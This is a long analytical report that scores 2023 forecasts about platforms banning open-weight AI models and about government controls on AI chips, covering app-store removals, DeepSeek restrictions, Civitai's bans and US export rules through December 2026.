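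In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google, Apple and Amazon all dropped Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, within about three days, though no law required them to. Cloudflare had stopped serving the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. Officials can also pressure companies in private. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, collects reports that Apple removed an app for tracking immigration officers after the Justice Department complained. Tsai guessed that people who already had the app could keep using it but couldn't update it or move it to a new phone.

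An open model would survive exclusion better than Parler did, because Parler stopped working when it lost its servers, while a downloaded model needs no server. Exclusion would therefore mostly affect people who did not yet have a model, or who lacked the skill to install one without an app store. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) argues that AI policy has implicitly assumed that models will keep running in large companies' data centres.

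### Stokes's forecast

Jon Stokes, who co-founded the technology site Ars Technica, expected the big platforms to do to open models what they had done to Parler. He wrote this in *Regulating AI won't protect Americans; it's about Big Tech having a monopoly*, an essay on the conservative site Blaze Media. The site's copy has no original date, but the essay is probably from February 2023, because it treats as news an interview that Stratechery published on 8 February, *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. The interview's date comes from *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google* (Taylor, 2023).

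Altman and Scott were confident that Microsoft would find a way to profit from AI search. Stokes argued that this required billions of people to keep typing their questions into a few companies' websites. He thought that a model of about 3 gigabytes, the size of a large mobile game, might answer 75% of people's everyday questions. If people could download one, Microsoft and Google would lose the customers they needed, so he concluded that the big companies had to "strangle the decentralized AI in its cradle".

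The size estimate was reasonable. A model's file size is roughly

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, but users can round them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a 3-gigabyte file holds 6 billion parameters. The smallest LLaMA model has 7 billion parameters and fits in 3.5 gigabytes, and hobbyists were running it on laptops by March 2023. It could not reliably answer 75% of anyone's questions, but later models of the same size are much better.

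Stokes expected companies to use the excuses that the models were full of copyright violations, could be coaxed into hate speech, would spread disinformation, and would produce fake pornography of real people, including children. Companies would then treat model files like pirated films or the plans for 3D-printed guns. A few large platforms could do this by agreement, without a new law. He named Google Play, Apple's app stores, AWS and Cloudflare, which "can and probably will come together" to impose an effective ban. He also thought it "increasingly likely" that unauthorised model files would become contraband, and that in five years everyone would still be sending their queries to Big Tech's servers, though he hoped he was wrong.

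The weak point in his reasoning is the list of companies. It omits Microsoft, which had the motive he described. Of the four platforms he listed, only Google Play belongs to a company with a search business to protect. Apple sells expensive phones and computers, and AI models that run on them give customers a reason to buy a better device. Amazon and Cloudflare earn money when customers run models on their servers, whoever made the models.

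### What the four platforms did

Apple's and Google's app stores both allow apps that run open models on the phone itself. PocketPal AI, which downloads models from Hugging Face and runs them offline, is in both stores. Draw Things has run Stable Diffusion, the open image model that Stokes used as his example, on iPhones since late 2022. Google's own app, AI Edge Gallery, runs open language models on phones. Apple publishes MLX, free software for running such models on its computers.

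The app stores have rules about AI, but none excludes open models as such. Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content to let users report offensive results. In November 2025, Apple told developers to get users' permission before sending their personal data to another company's AI. An app that keeps all data on the phone doesn't need this permission, so Apple's rule, if anything, slightly favors local models.

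Amazon and Cloudflare, which Stokes had expected to cut off open models, both now sell access to them. Amazon began offering Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. It added DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI's open-weight models on the day of their release that August. Cloudflare opened a service for running open models in September 2023, also with Llama 2. In November 2025 it agreed to buy Replicate, which offered customers more than 50,000 models.

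The platforms also faced less political pressure than Stokes expected. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, reports that most AI safety organisations, which might have been natural allies of a ban, stayed quietly neutral about open weights. A few proposed policies that would have made open models impossible, but described this as collateral damage. The post doubts that open-weight AI can last in the long run, but does not favour spending political capital on banning it.

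### What Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai remove

Websites that store model files have removed some of them, and Hugging Face did so before Stokes wrote. In 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, trained an open model called GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan and let it post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model. Hugging Face's rules forbid malicious software, harassment and sexual material involving children, among other things. It also scans uploads for hidden code, since opening files in some formats can run a program.

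GitHub has no rule against open models, though it mostly stores code rather than weights. It removes copied material when the copyright owner sends a valid complaint, as it did with LLaMA. In 2024 it also banned projects designed to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. It allows security researchers to publish hacking tools, within limits.

Sexual images have caused most of the problems with hosting open-weight models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre, reported that a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards where feasible. Runway, one of the companies behind the model, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason, but the model remained available through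 other users' copies.

In April 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and several others signed commitments, organised by the child protection charity Thorn, to keep their models from producing images of child abuse and to host other people's models responsibly. This was the closest thing to the agreement Stokes imagined, but Apple and Cloudflare did not sign, and the signatories did not promise to drop open models in general. Two of them, Meta and Mistral, were leading publishers of open weights.

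Civitai, a website where people share models for making images, had signed too. It is the best example of outside companies forcing a host to remove model files. Its users had uploaded many small LoRA models that each reproduce one person's face, and some people used these to make pornography. OctoML, which supplied some of the site's computing, stopped working with Civitai in December 2023 after the news site 404 Media reported on the images people were making there. In May 2025 Civitai's card payment company stopped serving it. That month the site banned models of real people, citing new laws and the demands of payment companies.

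Users copied thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. *The AI Exodus Begins* (404 Media, July 2025) introduces a series of articles on what the outlet calls a crackdown in the AI industry.

Civitai also blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025, as the child protection duties of Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. The Act requires sites that allow pornography to check visitors' ages properly, and the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Civitai said that a small company could not afford to comply. Britain had not banned the models, and British users could still get most of them elsewhere, but they had lost a major source. Critics of AI regulation had feared roughly this side effect on small hosts, though the law that caused it was about pornography and other harmful content.

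### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek's app and website send users' questions to its own servers, but DeepSeek also publishes model weights that anyone can run elsewhere. Privacy regulators acted against the app.

Italy acted first, when its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it used personal data. By the next day the app had disappeared from the Italian versions of both app stores, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

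Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade barriers, reports that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the DeepSeek app from app stores, and lists the measure as still in force. However, the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records DeepSeek's statement that it had removed the app itself, had never entered the Italian market and was not subject to European privacy law. The authority also found that the website still worked. According to *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the companies' claims conflicted with the authority's evidence and made it more suspicious.

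In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025 on the advice of the privacy regulator. Existing users could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, and downloads resumed on 28 April after the company changed its practices.

The German case came closest to the mechanism Stokes described, since an official, without a court order, asked Apple and Google to remove an AI app. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner told DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or make its data transfers lawful, according to Information Security Buzz, and DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it unlawfully sent users' personal data to China (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The two companies then had to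 review the report promptly and decide whether to remove the app. Neither appears to have announced a removal.

The commissioner had used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify an online platform of illegal content. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls this a potential game-changer, but warns that Apple and Google would become judges of complicated privacy disputes. Non-binding notices might then make an app illegal in one country and acceptable in another. The concern is justified, but the method works much better against apps than against model weights. DeepSeek's published models send no data to China when they run on someone else's computer, so the commissioner's complaint would not apply to them.

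Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its cloud in January 2025. In May, though, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the company did not allow employees to use DeepSeek's app and kept it out of the Windows app store.

### Bans on government devices

Governments have gone further with their own equipment. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices within weeks of R1's release, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced similar bills covering Chinese models more widely, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone using a state-run wireless network. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025, according to Yonhap's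 *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Taiwan and Australia imposed similar bans.

The federal government followed in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, but the public learned of it in October, when the department announced it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It does not cover national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026), the order's legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of what the government buys, and its stated reason is the risk to sensitive information.

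The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American company that built a product on DeepSeek's weights and ran it entirely on American servers could apparently lose its federal customers, even though no data would go to China. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that these products will be hard to track. The order therefore applies to the open model as well as the app, but only inside the government. Yonhap reports that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, and Congress's purchasing bills would not change that.

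### Nudify apps and companion chatbots

In 2026 Apple removed a number of AI "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. It removed several in July after being accused in legal action of leaving such tools on sale, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). In August it removed another, which had advertised on Meta's platforms, according to *Apple pulls AI 'nudify' app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026). In November it removed 19 apps that hid such tools behind ordinary features to get past its reviewers, according to *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (AppleInsider, 2026).

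Later that month Apple removed Talkie worldwide. Talkie lets people chat with invented characters, often romantically, and had 11 million monthly users. Reports had alleged that its characters sent sexual messages to children, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). Its owner, the Chinese company MiniMax, also publishes open-weight models, but Apple acted only against the app.

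Apple removed Talkie from the App Store, but on 28 November Google Play still offered it in the United States with a "Teen" rating, according to *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* (Kowalski, 2026). If Apple and Google could not coordinate quickly over sexual messages to children, a joint ban on a whole kind of software looks unlikely.

| What was excluded | Place and date | Who acted | Ground | Did it affect model files? |
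|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek, by its own account; then the privacy regulator | Privacy | No |
| DeepSeek's app, new downloads only | South Korea, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek, on the privacy regulator's advice | Privacy | No |
| DeepSeek's app (removal requested) | Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's privacy regulator | Data transfers to China | No |
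| DeepSeek on government devices | Several countries and US states, from early 2025 | Governments | Data security and Chinese origin | Sometimes, on those devices |
| DeepSeek and products built on it | US federal civilian agencies, order of July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Data security and Chinese origin | Yes, inside the agencies |
| Models of real people | Civitai, May 2025 | Civitai, under pressure from payment companies | Sexual imagery and consent | Yes |
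| The whole Civitai site | United Kingdom, July 2025 | Civitai, because of the Online Safety Act | Protection of children | Yes, for British visitors |
| Nudify apps | Apple's App Store, July to November 2026 | Apple | Sexual imagery | No |
| Talkie | Apple's App Store, November 2026 | Apple | Protection of children | No |

None of these exclusions came from the fear of weapons and cyberattacks that dominated the safety debate of 2023. Of the four excuses Stokes listed, only fake pornography led hosts to remove many model files after he wrote. Copyright owners have repeatedly sued AI companies, but in November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the weights do not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court took a stricter view in a case about song lyrics and OpenAI's models. Neither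 ruling led hosts to remove open models in large numbers.

### Who answers the queries

Stokes's third claim was about where people's AI queries go. Testing this well would require knowing what share of AI use happens on people's own machines. Nobody has a reliable figure, because companies can count only the requests their own servers receive, and a model can run on a laptop without its use being reported.

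Better figures exist for the use of open-weight models, wherever they run. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of different models, studied its own traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, estimated that open models accounted for 11% of business use that year, down from 19% in 2024. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models easily, so its figure is probably too high for the whole market. Menlo surveyed businesses, which often buy directly from the leading developers, and it is a large investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Both estimates predate the adoption of Chinese open models that House committee chairmen described in November 2026.

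Neither figure measures how decentralised AI is in Stokes's sense. A start-up that uses Llama through Amazon's cloud is using an open-weight model, but its queries go to a Big Tech server. Queries to most open-weight models large enough to compete with the best closed ones also go to such servers, because very few people own the hardware to run them. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, all sending their questions to servers that OpenAI rents or controls.

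Some people do run models locally, and the models keep improving. In November 2026 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, on a laptop. With 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for most phones but manageable on a good laptop. Apple builds its own small model into recent iPhones to summarise messages and rewrite text without sending them to a server. That model is closed, so it fits neither the future Stokes feared nor the one he wanted.

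### The scores

"Increasingly likely" is hard to convert to a probability, because it could describe a chance that has risen from 10% to 30%. The closest entry in the conversion table is "likely", at 0.70. Stokes gave no date for the joint ban or for the treatment of model files as contraband, so the deadline for both is 6 December 2026. The deadline for his claim about servers is five years after the essay, in about February 2028.

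| Forecaster and date | Claim | Jurisdiction and deadline | Probability | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes, February 2023 | Google Play, Apple, AWS and Cloudflare act together to ban decentralised AI in effect | Worldwide, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Did not happen | 0.49 |
| Stokes, February 2023 | Unauthorised model files are treated as contraband | Worldwide, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Partly happened | 0.49 |
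| Stokes, February 2023 | People still run all their queries on Big Tech's servers | Worldwide, February 2028 | 0.70 | Not yet due | None |

The prediction of a joint ban was clearly wrong, since all four platforms carry open models or apps that run them. Stokes was right that the companies could impose one. If an American administration wanted to ban Chinese models, they might well cooperate, as Apple did over the immigration app, but that ban would come from the government and would not cover American open models.

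The contraband claim is rated "partly happened" because some hosts treat a narrow group of model files as contraband. Civitai bans models of real people. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce images of child abuse, which would make such tools contraband in the ordinary sense. But Stokes meant model files in general, including any that could replace a search engine, and people can still legally download thousands of those, so the claim is scored as a miss. If "increasingly likely" is read as a probability of only 0.30, the score is 0.09.

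Stokes's comparison with 3D-printed guns suggests how a wider ban might have worked out. Thingiverse, a popular library of 3D designs, agreed to remove working gun models after pressure from Manhattan's district attorney. Many other sites still offered them, according to Slashdot's *Leading 3D Printing Site Bans Firearm Files*. Similarly, the models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face remained available.

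Stokes's claim about servers is the one most likely to hold up in 2028, though not literally. "All of our queries" is already false, because people like Willison run some of theirs on a laptop, and one such person in February 2028 would be enough to refute it. If Stokes meant nearly all queries from ordinary people, he will probably be right, but the cause would be the quality and convenience of the big companies' services, since the platforms he blamed have let anyone install the alternative.

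## Controls on chips and computing

Since October 2022 the United States has decided which foreign companies may buy the most advanced AI chips. In 2023 people often confused this policy with one in which a government would control the chips its own citizens buy or the programs they run at home. Export controls already existed and were likely to stay, while control of home computers would have needed new laws and, in some versions, new hardware.

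### Selling chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for exports of advanced AI chips to restricted countries. It sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, the chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

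Anyone who predicted in 2023 that the United States would restrict sales of AI chips to China was therefore predicting that an existing rule, popular with both parties, would continue. An unqualified "will" would have earned a Brier score of 0.0025, the same as Jeffries's best forecast, though making that forecast required only following the news. The rule also had little bearing on the future of home computers, because export law covers what goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals and gives BIS no general power over sales between Americans.

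### What people expected at home

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, made the most sweeping argument about home computers. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, he wrote in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that any effective AI regulation "would need to regulate personal computing" (Togelius, 2023).

Togelius contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium, special centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, so a weapons programme is fairly easy to notice. Training an AI model is mostly matrix multiplication, which any computer can do. He also thought that a limit on model size would fail because researchers would switch to methods it didn't cover, such as many small models working together. Officials would then have to watch what people compute on their own devices, using a definition of AI that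 kept changing. Togelius found this prospect horrible, and also unnecessary because he did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence.

Any computer can train a model, but the time required matters. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2023, the RTX 4090, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a third of the H100's speed. One card would need about 9,600 years to do 10^26 operations. Ten thousand cards would need about a year if they could work together as well as the chips in a data centre.

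Machines linked by home internet can't train a large model together because the connections are too slow, which is also why Howard's pooled gaming machines couldn't. In a common method of training, each machine calculates changes to the weights from its own share of the data, and then all the machines average their changes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange involves 140 gigabytes. An H100 can send that much to its neighbour in under a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take about three hours, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

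Engineers have trained working models across distant sites by making the exchanges less frequent and compressing them. But according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and it used proper AI chips.

Togelius predicted that if a government adopts effective AI safety regulation, that regulation will extend to personal computers. By "effective" he seems to have meant able to stop people from developing advanced AI by any method. No government has attempted this, so his condition has not been met. The laws in Europe, California and New York don't cover personal computers, but Togelius could fairly reply that they don't prevent anyone from building anything. Even if a government did try, the forecast would be hard to score, because a critic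 could call any rule that spared personal computers ineffective for that reason.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by 1a3orn, imagines a narrower restriction. In one of its stories, a hit film about a murderous AI frightens the United States into banning "interconnect between more than a handful of H100s". The ban would be severe because, although the chips would remain legal, nobody could use them together for a large training run. It would also be easier to enforce than Togelius's surveillance, because inspectors would visit data centres rather than homes. 1a3orn did not think this exact future particularly likely, but wrote that something like it "could happen" if fear drove policy. The story is a warning rather than a prediction, so this report does not score it.

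No government had banned such links by December 2026. In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from its export criteria because the slower-linked chips that Nvidia sold to China were still very useful for training. Some advocates have since proposed milder domestic controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to locate existing AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Measured by total processing performance, that is about 48 RTX 4090s, far more than people typically have at home, though a university department could own that many.

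*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on LessWrong, defended a scheme for regulating GPUs. Somebody had compared the scheme with the Clipper chip, the American government's failed attempt in the 1990s to get makers of encrypted phones to use a chip whose keys officials could obtain. The author replied that the comparison was unfair because "consumers will never interact with the regulatory infrastructure", which was the opposite of Togelius's forecast. Nobody adopted the scheme, so this forecast, like Togelius's, is untested.

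### What Yudkowsky wanted and what he expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that a superhuman AI could kill everyone. A week after the pause letter, he published an article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments to close all large GPU clusters, stop all large training runs, and limit the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to "track all GPUs sold" and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. These proposals get no score because Yudkowsky did not say that any government would adopt them.

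Yudkowsky's expectations appear elsewhere in the article, and jacquesthibs (2023) included the two most relevant ones in excerpts posted on a forum the same day. Yudkowsky wrote of the gap between how seriously people took the danger and how seriously they should have taken it: "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months." He was surely right by his own standards, since no major laboratory paused and no government closed a cluster. But nobody can measure such a gap, and even people who disagreed with him about everything else would have made the same forecast. He also wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long as the 60 years since people first proposed artificial intelligence, but the conversion table has no number for "could."

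More than three years later, nobody tracks all GPUs sold, but people still propose doing so. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has recommended that the United States build a registry of AI chips. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a memo written after the government abandoned a large export rule in May 2025, recommends chip registration and location checks to the Commerce Department.

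### Friedberg and the edge of the network

David Friedberg, an investor and one of the four hosts of the technology podcast *All-In*, addressed the same subject six months before Togelius. He did so in episode 129, which All-In Predictions' *E129* (2025) dates to 19 May 2023, when the hosts discussed Altman's testimony to the Senate three days earlier. Friedberg said that regulators had no great or easy way to do the job people wanted to give them, and that there "certainly won't be in 5 or 10 years", once models moved onto people's own devices. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that collects the hosts' forecasts, takes the job to be tracking, auditing and approving which models run on which machines.

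Friedberg's "certainly" counts as a probability of 0.95, and the forecast comes due between May 2028 and May 2033. The website also judged it too early to call. By August 2026 he had a different reason for the same conclusion. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of a later episode, reports his view that self-improving AI will make traditional oversight obsolete, and that laboratories could then move to lenient countries, needing only chips, electricity and an internet connection. This argument is weaker than his earlier one about home devices because the American government already controls chips. People can run a downloaded model on a laptop without permission, but a laboratory needs an export licence or an exemption to move 100,000 chips abroad.

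### How the export rules changed

American rules on chips changed almost every year after 2022, not always in the same direction.

| Date | Measure | What it controls | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wider export rule | Advanced chips for companies from arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate | In force, with amendments |
| January 2024 | Proposed rule on cloud customers | Foreigners who rent American servers | No final rule before Biden left office |
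| December 2024 | Rule on equipment and memory | Chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need | In force |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Chips for most of the world, and the weights of the largest closed models | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and formally removed most of it in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Rule on sales to China | Chips similar to Nvidia's H200 | In force |
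| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese and other restricted companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The October 2023 rule introduced most of the ideas that BIS has used since. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule required a licence for chip exports to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the controls by ordering chips for an office in Singapore.

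The rule also required exporters to notify BIS before shipping a few models of high-end gaming chip to restricted countries. The requirement covered the RTX 4090 because its TPP is about 5,300. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China. This is the closest any AI rule has come to restricting ordinary gaming computers, but it affected only exporters, and American shops kept selling the original.

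The diffusion rule was much broader. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as expanding controls on China and a few other countries into a worldwide system. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely. Most other countries would have had national limits equal to about 50,000 H100s each until 2027, although a foreign buyer could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year that didn't count toward the limit.

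The rule also applied export controls to model weights for the first time. They covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule left out open weights partly because American export law does not generally cover information that anyone can freely obtain. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which avoided a situation where foreigners could download a strong open model but not buy access to the weights of a weaker closed one. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional welcomed this exemption but questioned the purpose of the restrictions if open models were nearly as good as closed ones.

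Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in effect for another 18 months, which left companies unsure what was still illegal. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The same guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

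Policy towards China loosened during the same period. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest letting China have the best American chips. In April the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit within the 2023 limits. It allowed the sales again in July, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the money.

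The January 2026 rule added part of this to the export regulations. BIS now considers applications for chips of about that strength one by one, but keeps a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must check its customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

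A 2023 forecast that chip controls on China would continue would have been correct, but a forecast that they would steadily tighten would not.

### The rule on foreign data centres

A Chinese company could use American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in Malaysia, training a model there over the internet and downloading the weights. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the best-known case, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

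Days later, on 16 November, BIS issued a rule on data centres. According to BIS (2026), officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Sites that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing among several small sites. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving the chips may need a licence then.

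Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. The Commerce Secretary thought chips sent to these five countries were unusually likely to end up somewhere else, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

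The new rule also removed the diffusion rule's category for closed model weights. The government had already restricted closed models another way in June, by banning foreigners from using two Anthropic models, according to the digital rights group EFF.

### Buying chips at home

As of 6 December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China do not require ordinary buyers to register AI chips or get a licence for them, and do not limit how many they may buy. No other country is known to have adopted such a rule.

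The United States came closest to domestic registration under Biden's executive order, which also required companies to report to the government the existence and location of any single-site computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. That is 25,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on how one counts an operation. The requirement applied to a handful of companies and ended with the order.

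In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies. American companies that rent out servers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help hackers. The rule targeted foreign customers, but companies would have had to ask every customer, including Americans, to find out who was foreign. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

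Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it was still before Congress in 2026. It would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. One way is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Beijing, but not what the chip is computing. The bill covers exports, but critics could reasonably worry that American customers would also get chips with this feature, since manufacturers prefer not to make two versions.

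In September 2025, according to news reports, China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips, a reason for restricting purchases that the critics of 2023 did not consider.

### Plan A and the home computer

The argument that Togelius began resumed in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would know where nearly all of the other's AI chips were. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, gives the target as 98.5%, with auditors checking the sites.

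Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, defended it on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers such as Google, and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. Alexander compared this with how the United States regulates addictive medicines, which requires a lot of paperwork from manufacturers and pharmacies and annoys doctors and patients, but which nobody calls a police state.

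Alexander argued that AI chips are so different from consumer chips that the rules could ignore consumer chips. An H100, for example, costs about $40,000. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. Under the plan, however, if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, governments might have to cap and tax it, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expected production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

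Some readers of Astral Codex Ten considered this exception the main issue. One had built a home computer cheaply from old server parts and did not want a chip that controlled what its owner could do with it. Another doubted that anyone could make a chip that handles graphics but not AI, since both are mostly additions and multiplications. A third predicted that chipmakers would sell a product just below any legal limit, that it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that officials would then lower the limit until it covered nearly everything. Others replied that AI chips are built for a narrow kind of calculation, that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time, and that gamers might have to accept slightly worse graphics.

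The history of export controls partly supports the prediction of escalation. Nvidia designed chips just below the 2022 limit, and a year later BIS rewrote the limit, which then covered those chips and one gaming card. But BIS did not come close to restricting ordinary computers, and by 2026 it was allowing sales to China that it would have refused in 2023.

Plan A would impose conditions on American companies buying chips for use in America, which worried the critics. Alexander pointed out that the Trump administration had quietly adopted similar conditions, including customer checks and independent testing of chips, in January 2026, and that nobody had called it a dystopia. This is his best comparison, but it is less convincing than it looks because the January conditions apply to companies that want to export certain chips to China.

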